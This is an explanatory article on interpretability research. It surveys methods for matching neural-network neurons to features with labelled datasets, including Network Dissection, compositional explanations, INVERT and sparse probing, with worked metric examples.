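# Mapping neurons to the features they encode, with and without predefined feature datasets

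## Neurons, features and the three parts of a feature dataset

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in this arithmetic, so nobody knows in advance what any part of the network does. The smallest parts researchers usually examine are neurons, the units that make up a layer. A neuron in an image network may output a high value whenever the picture contains fur, and one in a language model may do so whenever the text is in French. Researchers call such properties of the input "features" (or "concepts" in work on images), and they pair neurons with features to understand what a network has learned.

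Pairing a neuron with the wrong feature can do harm. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) imagine a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. Its users believe one neuron detects lung opacity, but it responds to markings that particular hospitals print on their images.

The classic way to match a neuron to a feature uses a feature dataset, which consists of inputs, a list of candidate features, and labels recording which inputs have which features. These datasets take work to build and contain only the features somebody thought to include. Several newer methods work without some or all of this labelled data, though they differ in what they omit and in what researchers can still learn from them.

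### Activations, features and the French neuron

A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function, the activation function:

$$h_j=\sum_i w_{ij}\,z_i,\qquad z_j=\sigma(h_j)$$

The result $z_j$ is the neuron's activation. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Combined with all the layers before it, a neuron is a function from an input to one number. Researchers often have to average activations to get that number, because a language model computes a separate activation for every token (a word or a piece of a word), and the "neuron" in a convolutional image network is a channel, which produces a map of values across the image.

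A neuron "fires" or "activates" on an input when its activation is far from its usual value. Wang, Di and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning from Emergence* that the field has no agreed threshold for how far it must be. The deviation can also be downwards. In a follow-up, *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) show a neuron whose value for English text falls below its average.

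The standard example is a neuron for French. Wang and colleagues recorded one in Pythia 410M, a small open language model. Its activations on French text are clearly separated from its activations on other languages. For comparison, they picked an arbitrary neuron, number 333 in layer 3, whose activations vary slightly and in much the same way across languages.

"The text is French" is clearly a feature, but a general definition is harder to give. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three:

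- Any function of the input. This lets in arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car".
- Any property that people can understand. This shuts out whatever a network has discovered and people have not, for instance some chemical regularity that helps to predict how proteins fold.
- Any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Elhage and colleagues prefer this one, while admitting that it is slightly circular.

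Work that relies on labels more or less has to use the second definition, because someone must recognise a feature to label it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a feature as an interpretable property of the input that most humans would recognise.

A monosemantic neuron activates for exactly one feature, and a polysemantic neuron for several unrelated ones. Gurnee and colleagues found a clear example of a polysemantic neuron in the smallest Pythia model. It activates on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated word sequences.

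The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons. This is possible because, although a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because the presence of one feature looks like a faint presence of its neighbours, but this does little harm as long as features seldom occur together. Gurnee and colleagues found the same arrangement in a real language model. Three neurons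 in one layer of Pythia 1B each fire on "social security" and on many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

### Why a single neuron might mean anything

If features are directions in the space of activations, it is not obvious why any of them should line up with a neuron, and in some parts of a network there is no reason to expect it. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input of a language model. Applying any invertible linear transformation to all the embeddings, and its inverse to the weights that follow, would give a model that behaves identically but in which every coordinate means something different.

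An elementwise activation function rules this trick out. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the coordinates before applying it changes the result. This makes the axes it acts along special, and they are called a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for these axes and regard a privileged basis as the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons, although superposition works against this alignment.

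Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested the causal part of this argument. He trained small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) on images, but applied the activation function along directions other than the standard axes. After training, the activations clustered around the new directions and did not align with individual neurons. So the activation function determines which directions the activations align with, at least in small networks. Bird acknowledges that clustering along a direction does not by itself show that the direction has a nameable meaning.

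Large models provide similar evidence. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that accounts for its choice between singular and plural verbs. They needed about a hundred times fewer units when they used activations taken straight after the nonlinearity than when they used the layer's outputs, which are linear mixtures of those activations. With a better attribution method, around 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost completely.

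None of this makes the neurons monosemantic, and a neuron that looks monosemantic at its highest activations can look polysemantic at lower ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons with the units of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a layer using a larger set of rarely active units. The neurons were about as interpretable as the transcoder units when both were judged by their highest activations, but noticeably less interpretable when the examples came from the whole range of activations.

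### Encoding one feature, encoding only that feature, and being used

Calling a neuron a "French neuron" could mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the neuron encodes French, that it encodes nothing else, or that the network uses it to handle French.

Comparing a neuron's activations on French and other texts is enough to show that it encodes French. Showing that it encodes *only* French is much harder, and Gurnee and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove it at present. Their French neuron also fires on French names in text that is not French, and whether this counts against the claim depends on what one means by French. The neuron could also encode a second feature that is rare enough to miss among billions of tokens. They had already met this problem with neurons for two-word phrases such as "prime factors". Many of these neurons separated their phrase almost perfectly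 from the contrasting examples in the test set, but fired on a huge variety of other phrases in a larger body of text.

Testing whether later parts of the network use the neuron's output requires an intervention, usually ablation, which fixes that output at a constant. When Gurnee and colleagues set a single French neuron to zero, prediction error on French text rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The larger model evidently has other ways of processing French.

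A neuron can activate selectively for a feature without having an effect on the model's output that is specific to that feature. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) cites two results on neurons selected for activating unevenly across languages. Tang and colleagues reported that switching such neurons off damages the model's performance in the language concerned, but when Le and Li later intervened on neurons chosen this way, they measured a language specificity near zero. *CRANE* (2026) therefore defines a set of neurons as specific to a language only if intervening on them hurts performance in that language disproportionately. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) make the same distinction between input-based explanations, which describe what makes a neuron activate, and output-based ones, which describe how its activation affects the network's output. They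 consider both equally important, but most existing methods supply only the first kind.

### Inputs, list and labels

Gurnee and colleagues' language data, drawn from the proceedings of the European Parliament, illustrate the three parts of a feature dataset. The probing inputs are more than 28,000 texts, the feature list is nine languages, and the labels record which language each text is in. Wang and colleagues describe such a dataset as a partition, a division of the inputs into non-overlapping sets $C_1,\dots,C_m$ that together cover all the inputs. A partition suits languages, but a photograph can contain both fur and grass, so it needs a separate yes-or-no label for each feature.

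People tend to speak of needing or not needing "a dataset", as though the three parts came as a package. They do not, and a method can drop one while keeping the others:

- *Without human labels.* One can keep the images and the list and let a second model estimate how likely it is that each feature appears in each image.
- *Without collected examples of the feature.* One can keep the list and have an image generator produce pictures of each feature, so that the prompt doubles as the label. Oikarinen and colleagues point out a leak in this: the ordinary images that serve as the contrast may contain the feature too, and nobody has marked them.
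- *Without list or labels.* Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran the same 10 million or so tokens through pairs of independently trained language models and kept the pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match in activation. This establishes that a neuron recurs from model to model. What it responds to, a person still has to find out.

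Probing inputs are the hardest part to give up, because without them there are no activations to record and only the weights can be studied. The choice of inputs also affects which feature a neuron appears to encode, even when the labels are good. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of the feature "is a politician". If every input is a person's name, researchers cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general. Mixing politicians' names with random words instead leaves them unable to distinguish it from a neuron for people.

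### The mapping problem and its measures

Most methods that end with a named feature solve some version of one problem, which Yan and colleagues write as

$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c\in C}\ \mathrm{sim}(f,c;D)$$

The neuron $f$ is a function that gives an activation for each input. Each candidate feature $c$ is a function that gives the probability that an input has the feature. $D$ is the set of probing inputs, $C$ is the list of features, and the labels are the values of each $c$ on $D$. The method computes how similar $f$ is to each feature in $C$ on the inputs in $D$, and returns the most similar one.

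The formula always returns a feature from the dataset, even when none of them fits the neuron. Given a list of nine languages and a neuron that responds to legal vocabulary, it will still return a language, so the winning feature means little without its score.

Many scores first turn the activation into a yes or no, for example by counting the top 5% of activations as firing. Suppose that a researcher runs 1,000 texts through a model, that 50 of them are French, and that the neuron fires on 60, of which 45 are French:

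| | French | Not French | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Neuron does not fire | 5 | 935 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the inputs activating the neuron that have the feature: 45/60, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the inputs with the feature that activate the neuron: 45/50, or 0.90. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.75\times 0.90}{0.75+0.90}\approx 0.82$$

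Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of cases where the neuron fires and the text is French, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. Here it is 45/65, or 0.69. Accuracy is a poor guide here because most texts are not French. The neuron's accuracy is 98%, but a neuron that never fired would still score 95%.

F1 and IoU always rank candidate features in the same order because, as Oikarinen and colleagues show, $F_1 = 2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$. They use "recall" for what is called precision above, and vice versa, because they treat the neuron's activation as the truth and the feature as a prediction of it. Gurnee and colleagues instead treat the neuron as a detector and the label as the truth. Both conventions are legitimate, but a "recall" of 0.75 in one paper may be a precision of 0.75 in another.

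Gurnee and colleagues take high recall with low precision as a sign that the neuron is polysemantic or encodes something broader than the label. High precision with low recall suggests that it encodes something narrower, such as French nouns. In the example, the 15 texts that are not French help explain the low precision. If they are English articles about Paris, the neuron is probably still about French in some wider sense, but if they are recipes and computer code, it probably is not.

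### The dispute over predefined features

Wang and colleagues object to requiring this matching. They write that earlier methods "need to first find the neuron-feature relationships" in a manually defined dataset before they can identify a neuron as monosemantic. Their own score, the Monosemantic Scale, skips that step and measures only how far an activation lies from the neuron's average, relative to its usual spread. They wanted to suppress monosemantic neurons *while* a network was training, but matching against labels is slow and normally waits until training is over. They also object on principle, because people define features as they please and have no common list. One study considers about 100 features and another up to 100,000.

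The contrast is real but too broad. The studies described as dependent on labelled features include work with sparse autoencoders, which learn their own set of units from a layer's activations, and Gurnee and colleagues class that technique as unsupervised. The Monosemantic Scale still needs probing inputs to average over. It can identify a neuron as probably monosemantic, but not whether the neuron's one feature is French or Python code. Since "monosemantic" means "responding to one *feature*", a score computed without reference to features can only be a stand-in, and its value depends on how well it agrees with methods that use them.

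Researchers take roughly four approaches to this. The first matches neurons to labelled features, using measures like those above or sparse probing, which trains a classifier that can use only a few neurons. The second has a separate model describe in words what a neuron responds to, without a predefined list of features. The third, which Wang and colleagues use, scores a neuron from its own activations or weights without naming the feature. The fourth also leaves the feature unnamed, but measures how similar the inputs that activate the neuron are to one another.

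## Matching neurons to labelled concepts in images

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) names neurons in image networks by matching them against labelled images. This gives a named concept for a neuron and a score for how well the concept fits. Anyone with the same images and labels can repeat the test, and the scores can be compared between networks. A simpler method is to look at the image patches that activate a neuron most and write down what they have in common, but this is slow and relies on a person to interpret the patches.

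More basically, Bau and colleagues needed a list of concepts drawn up by people because they define interpretability as alignment with concepts that people recognise. They chose this definition because a neuron mixes up two concepts only if people regard them as two. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) give another reason to avoid methods such as CLIP-Dissect, which use a second, pretrained model to produce the explanation. The second model is itself hard to explain.

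### Network Dissection step by step

Network Dissection requires images with labels showing where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues therefore merged five existing datasets into Broden, the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset", which covers 1,197 concepts across scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels are masks that mark the exact pixels showing the concept, while scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black" for one on a black cat's leg.

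The method then treats each channel of a convolutional network as if its job were to draw these masks:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's activation map, which is much coarser than the image.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the channel $k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the label masks, filling in the new values by bilinear interpolation (weighted averages of the neighbouring ones). Mark a pixel as active if its value reaches $T_k$.
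4. For each concept $c$, compare the active pixels $M_k(x)$ with the labelled pixels $L_c(x)$, adding up over the images $x$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

5. Give the channel the name of the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a detector for that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

The sums in step 4 leave out images that have no labels of the concept's type. For example, the sums for "boat" leave out photographs without any object labels, because these could contain unlabelled boats.

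Suppose the images contain 10 million pixels in total, and all of them have labels of every type. The channel is then active on about 50,000 pixels. Three of the candidates might score as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Labelled and active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 900,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 / 920,000 = 0.03 |
| Boat | 10,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 / 57,000 = 0.05 |
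| Water | 120,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 / 150,000 = 0.13 |

The channel counts as a water detector even though more of its active pixels are green than show water. The dataset contains many green pixels on which the channel is inactive, and these enlarge the union for green.

Every channel is active on the same small share of pixels, which keeps all the scores down, so a cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds. If the 50,000 active pixels lay at random, the expected IoU with water would be about 0.004, and no concept, however common, would be expected to score above 0.005. Chance can produce somewhat higher scores than this, because real activations come in patches and the method picks the best of more than a thousand concepts. The size of a concept also limits its score. Even if every active pixel were green, the IoU for green would be only 50,000 / 900,000, or about 0.06, and a concept covering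 more than an eighth of all pixels could never pass the cut-off. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank.

### What the channels matched

The 2017 experiments covered image networks of the time, such as AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. Colour and texture detectors dominated in the early layers, and object and part detectors became more common in the later ones. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects.

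People agreed with Network Dissection's labels more often in late layers than in early ones. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, tested this on an AlexNet trained on scenes. Human raters could settle on a description for 57 of the 96 channels in its first layer and 194 of the 256 in its fifth. Of these nameable channels, 36 in the first layer were colour channels, and 114 in the fifth were object channels. Raters accepted Network Dissection's label for 37% of the nameable channels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, compared with 82% and 91% for descriptions written by people. Zhou, Bau and colleagues attribute the low agreement in the first layer to Broden, whose colours and textures describe only a minority of those channels well.

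Network Dissection also provided early evidence that individual neurons match labelled concepts better than random directions in a layer's activation space do. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the fifth layer of AlexNet, so that each new channel was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the rotated layer contains the same information.

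Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, dissected a VGG-16 network trained on 365 kinds of scene. The 512 channels of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the channels matched 28 kinds of object, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. The researchers no longer relied on people to label the probing images by hand, which had been one part of the feature dataset. Instead, a segmentation model, which is a network trained to mark where objects are, drew the masks for 1,825 concepts.

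*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes such results, arguing that only a small fraction of channels exceed an IoU of 0.04 even in ResNet, that the best published examples reach only about 0.3, and that a match does not show that the network uses the channel for the concept.

In experiments published in 2020 by Bau and colleagues, one VGG-16 channel matched "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09. Yet a simple threshold on its peak activation separated airplanes from other objects in a different dataset with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. A channel can evidently detect a concept fairly well while tracing its outline badly. To test whether the network uses such channels, the researchers set the four that mattered most for recognising ski resorts to zero, and accuracy on that class fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. The four had matched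 snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 brought accuracy on ski resorts close to chance, while accuracy over all classes hardly changed. This is good evidence that the channels matter for recognising ski resorts, but weaker evidence that their concept labels are right, because the researchers chose the channels by their effect on the class and looked up the concepts afterwards.

### Combining concepts into formulas

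A single word is often a poor description of a channel. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept Broden's labels but described each channel with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". These formulas are easy to apply to the label masks, since OR takes the pixels with either label, AND takes the pixels with both, and AND NOT removes the pixels with the label that follows it.

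In the invented example, suppose "river" has 30,000 labelled pixels of its own and the channel is active on 12,000 of them. "Water OR river" then has 150,000 labelled pixels, 32,000 of them active, so its IoU is 32,000 / 168,000, or 0.19. Suppose also that 70,000 of those pixels are blue, and only 7,000 of the blue ones are active. Excluding blue leaves 80,000 labelled pixels, 25,000 of them active, and the IoU rises to 25,000 / 105,000, or 0.24.

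There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. Each step combines the ten best formulas so far with every concept in the list and keeps the ten best results, until the formulas reach a maximum length. For the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One channel that Network Dissection had labelled "bullring" responded to sports grounds in general, except football fields, and its IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17.

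Some of this gain is automatic, since a search that allows longer formulas can still return the short ones and so should not do worse. The formulas themselves are more informative than the rise in IoU. Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen channels and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination, while 31% joined at least some unrelated concepts, which they took as polysemanticity. Some formulas made sense only on closer inspection. For example, one channel detects vertical rails, which Broden has no label for, and its formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". A formula can thus point to a concept missing from the list, but a person has to look at the images to recognize it.

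A neuron that is easy to describe does not necessarily help the network. In the scene network, accuracy tended to be higher when neurons with a higher IoU were active (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas also tested a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, and there the correlation was −0.60. The neurons that formulas described best implemented crude rules, such as predicting a contradiction when the second sentence contains "sleeping".

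Beam search can miss the best formula because it cannot undo earlier choices. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built a search that provably finds the formula with the highest IoU. It calculates an upper limit on the IoU that each partial formula could still reach and discards those that cannot lead to the best formula. On Broden, beam search returned a different formula from this search for 9% of the channels in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The loss in IoU was small, with the affected ResNet channels averaging 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the best formula.

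A formula can be misleading even when it scores as well as another. For one channel, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the channel ignores ball pits in dining rooms. Broden has no such pictures, so it provides no evidence for this. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which fits the pixels equally well without implying this.

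### Looking below the highest activations

Both Network Dissection and compositional explanations describe only the top 0.5% of a channel's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extended the search to the rest. It used a clustering algorithm to sort each channel's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for the best formula of up to three concepts in each range. A faster search made this practical by cutting the time per channel from about an hour to under two minutes.

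The average IoU over the five ranges was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for ordinary compositional explanations and 0.05 for Network Dissection. This average overstates the improvement, because the lowest range scored 0.27 and the highest only 0.09, and the formulas for the lowest range were mostly strings of common colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of formula from untrained networks, and concluded that the search returns these formulas by default when the activations carry no particular meaning. In the network they studied most closely, 93% of the lowest ranges had default formulas, compared with 37% of the second lowest and almost none of the top three.

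Across the middle ranges, one channel responded to streets, in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues counted a channel as polysemantic if the formulas for its different ranges were unrelated. About 85% of the channels they inspected met this definition, though they warn that these judgements are subjective. Mu and Andreas's figure, for the highest activations alone, was 31%. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that the lower ranges affect the network's predictions about as much as the narrow top range does.

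### Doing without masks

Drawing masks by hand is the most expensive part of building a dataset like Broden. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) instead used a segmentation model that accepts any list of words and marks the pixels that best fit each one. For 512 channels of a scene network, formulas based on these masks fitted about as well as formulas based on human-drawn masks. In the lowest activation range, the IoU was 0.21 with the model's masks and 0.22 with the human-drawn ones. In the highest range, it was 0.08 and 0.07, respectively. The method removes the need for human labels, but users still have to supply the list of words.

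Bykov and colleagues avoid masks altogether. Their method, INVERT, needs to know only whether an image contains a concept, which makes it usable for neurons that have no activation map. It reduces each neuron to one number per image, averaging over the map if there is one, and ranks the concepts by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

$$\mathrm{AUC}(f,c)=\frac{1}{|D_0|\,|D_1|}\sum_{x\in D_0}\sum_{y\in D_1}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x)<f(y)\right]$$

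$D_1$ is the set of images with the concept and $D_0$ the set without it. AUC is the fraction of all pairs, with one image from each set, in which the neuron $f$ is more active on the image with the concept. A perfect detector scores 1, and a neuron whose activity is unrelated to the concept scores about 0.5. AUC doesn't require an activation threshold. It is equivalent to the statistic of the Mann–Whitney U test, a standard significance test, so INVERT can report how likely a score that high would be by chance, which Network Dissection can't do for its low scores.

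To compare the two methods, Bykov and colleagues used output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each stands for one of the network's classes. On three image classification networks, INVERT named 73% to 87% of these neurons correctly and Network Dissection about 19%. This comparison favoured INVERT, because these neurons output a single number per image and Network Dissection works by comparing maps. On two segmentation networks, whose outputs are maps, the methods performed almost equally, with INVERT ahead by 98.8% to 95.1% on one and a tie on the other. INVERT achieved this without the masks, which is more telling than its lead on the classification networks.

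A neuron can have a high AUC but low precision when the concept is rare. One ResNet-18 neuron scored 0.96 for "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which applies to 150 of the 50,000 images. An AUC of 0.96 means that, on average, an image of these vehicles ranks below 4% of the other images, or about 2,000 of them. By default, INVERT tends to pick narrow concepts like this one, so users can set a minimum share of images that the concept must cover. With the minimum at 1%, the same neuron got a broader formula about public transport and motor vehicles, and the AUC dropped to 0.82.

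Labels for whole images are also easy to add. INVERT had labelled another ResNet-18 neuron "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues already suspected that the network relied on Chinese watermarks, which made the test easy. They stamped Chinese text on 50 images and Latin text on another 50, then added both groups to the dataset. The neuron's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The neuron is one of the three with the largest weights for the class "carton".

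### Drawing on a larger list of concepts

Concept induction is meant to avoid depending on a short list of candidate concepts. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, took their candidates from a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. For each neuron, they collected the images that activate it ($P$) and the images that do not ($N$), and a logical reasoning program searched for a description that covers $P$ and excludes $N$. A description's coverage score is the share of images in $P$ and $N$ that it sorts correctly.

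The figure of two million classes somewhat overstates the range of available concepts. An image is linked to the hierarchy only through the objects that people have labelled in it, and each label must exactly match the name of a class. The hierarchy links "door" to more general classes, but objects that nobody labelled are left out.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) ran the most recent test of the method in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, using SUN2012, a collection of labelled scenes. They examined the 64 neurons of a dense layer, a layer near the output whose neurons each give one number per image. They checked each name by searching Google for new images of it and running them through the network. They counted a name as confirmed if at least 80% of these images activated the neuron. They confirmed names for 32 of the 64 neurons, compared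 with 19 in the earlier study on ADE20K, another collection of scenes.

The rise from 19 to 32 confirmed neurons may come from differences in the networks and scenes, so it does not show that the method has improved or that SUN2012 suits it better. The ADE20K network was a ResNet50V2 and the SUN2012 network an InceptionV3, and they learned slightly different sets of ten scenes. Only the SUN2012 set included snowy mountains, and six of the 32 confirmed neurons have the label "snowy mountain".

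The 80% test also measures only recall, so a neuron that fires on almost everything would pass it. Sen Sarma and colleagues set aside a fifth of the Google images to compare each neuron's response to its own concept with its response to the others. The "crosswalk" neuron was fairly selective, firing on 95% of crosswalk images and 23% of the rest. The "fence" neuron fired on every fence image but also on 79% of the rest. Of the 32 confirmed neurons, 19 fired on more than half of the images for other concepts, though 29 responded more strongly to their own concept by a statistically significant margin. The names are therefore partly accurate, but few of the neurons look monosemantic.

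### Scoring how exclusive a match is

A score that looks at one concept at a time cannot show whether a neuron is reserved for that concept. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, measure this separately. Their first score, saliency, is the normalised mutual information between a neuron's activation and a label: how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about whether the concept is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike IoU or AUC, it can also pick up a neuron whose activation *falls* when the concept is present. The second score, selectivity, is the concept's share of the neuron's total saliency over all $C$ concepts in the list:

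$$\mathrm{selectivity}(i,j)=\frac{\mathrm{saliency}(i,j)}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathrm{saliency}(i,c)}$$

ConceptTracer tests whether a match is a coincidence by shuffling the labels among the inputs many times and counting how often the shuffled data score as high as the real data.

Knauer and colleagues have tried matching neurons to labelled concepts in tables of hospital data rather than in images. They examined TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, using emergency patients' records as inputs and diagnostic codes as concepts. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for any diagnosis.

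A neuron's selectivity score depends heavily on the list of concepts. A neuron equally related to every concept scores 1/24, or 0.04, on the list of 24 broad diagnoses and 1/354, or 0.003, on the list of 354 specific ones. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same list, and even a score of 1 would mean only that the neuron is unrelated to the other concepts on that list.

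## Finding the neuron for a labelled feature in language models

Network Dissection and its successors start with a neuron and look for the concept that fits it best. In language models, researchers have mostly searched in the other direction. They choose a feature, such as "the text is French", collect texts with and without it, and look for the neurons that tell the two groups apart. In the notation of the mapping problem, the feature $c$ is now fixed and the search runs over a set of neurons $F$:

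$$\hat f=\arg\max_{f\in F}\ \mathrm{sim}(f,c;D)$$

This search always returns a neuron, even if none of them encodes the feature. It also leaves most of the model unexamined, because a study might cover a hundred features while a mid-sized model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. A feature can also be spread over several neurons, so the search may have to look for a group instead of a single neuron.

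### Ranking neurons by the weights of a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a labelled feature from a network's activations. If it does well on new data, the activations contain information about the feature. Most early probes used a whole layer at once and so gave no indication of which neurons mattered. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, read this off the probe's weights. They trained linear probes on translation and language models of the time to predict, for example, each word's part of speech, then ranked the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. Their training loss included an "elastic net" penalty on the weights $\theta$:

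$$\lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The first term (the L1 penalty) pushes most weights to zero, so only a few neurons contribute. The second (the L2 penalty) spreads weight over neurons that carry the same information, whereas the L1 penalty alone would tend to keep one of them and drop the others.

Some features were concentrated in far fewer neurons than others. Information about months was encoded in a couple of neurons, while nouns and verbs each involved several dozen. The ten words that most activated one neuron were nine months and "presidential".

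The ranking identified useful neurons. In an English translation model, the probe's accuracy on parts of speech was 93.5% with all neurons. It fell to 69.8% when Dalvi and colleagues silenced all but the top 10%, and to 15.8% when they kept only the bottom 10%. But a new probe trained on that bottom 10% reached 80.6%, so neurons with small weights can contain a lot of information about the feature.

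Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, objected to the usual test of such rankings, which gave the top $k$ neurons back to the probe that had ranked them and measured its accuracy. High accuracy could reflect a good ranking or just a good probe.

To separate the two, they tested each of two probes with its own neuron ranking, the other probe's ranking, reversed rankings and random rankings. They did this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, mostly in a multilingual version of the language model BERT. In almost half of the combinations, top-ranked neurons did better than random ones, and random ones did better than bottom-ranked ones, as one would hope. In the rest, one probe did better with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than the other did with its own top-ranked ones. One of the probes was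 accurate partly because it had memorised which words had which labels.

Antverg and Belinkov's second objection was that a probe finds information present in the activations, whether or not the model uses it. They compared the two probes' rankings with one that needs no probe and orders neurons by how much their average activation differs between labels. This ranking usually did worse than the other two in the probing tests, but it was better at finding neurons that affected the model's output. When they shifted 50 of its top neurons towards the average for the other grammatical gender in Spanish, 37% of the model's predictions became the same word in the wrong gender, as intended. Setting 50 neurons from the same ranking to zero caused errors in only 1% of predictions, and none were the intended change of gender. The lack of an effect from ablating a neuron is therefore weak evidence that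 the model doesn't use it.

### Sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues limited the number of neurons that the probe itself may use. Their $k$-sparse probe is a linear classifier that predicts that the feature is present when

$$b+\sum_{j\in S} w_j a_j>0,\qquad |S|\le k$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and $S$ is the set of neurons with non-zero weights. With $k=1$, the probe is a threshold on one neuron.

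Neurons here are the units in the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Gurnee and colleagues recorded their activations immediately after the activation function, GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The model then applies a linear map to these values, so later layers can also compute a weighted sum of them.

The difficult part is choosing $S$. A layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons, which gives about 2 million possible pairs and 300 trillion possible sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing:

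- *Mean difference* takes the neurons whose average activation differs most between inputs with and without the feature.
- *The F-statistic* also compares averages, but a difference counts for less if the neuron's activations vary a lot within each group.
- *Mutual information*, which also underlies ConceptTracer's saliency score, can pick up a neuron that takes middling values when the feature is present, although a single threshold could not make much use of one.
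- *L1 weights* come from a probe trained on many neurons with an L1 penalty. The $k$ neurons with the largest absolute weights are kept.
- *Adaptive thresholding* trains a probe on many neurons, discards those with the smallest weights, and retrains on the rest, repeating this until $k$ remain.
- *Optimal sparse probing* searches the sets of neurons directly. It maintains a lower bound on the training loss that any set could achieve, tightens the bound as it tries more sets, and stops when the best set found so far reaches it.

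Whatever the selection method, Gurnee and colleagues then trained a fresh logistic regression probe on the chosen neurons.

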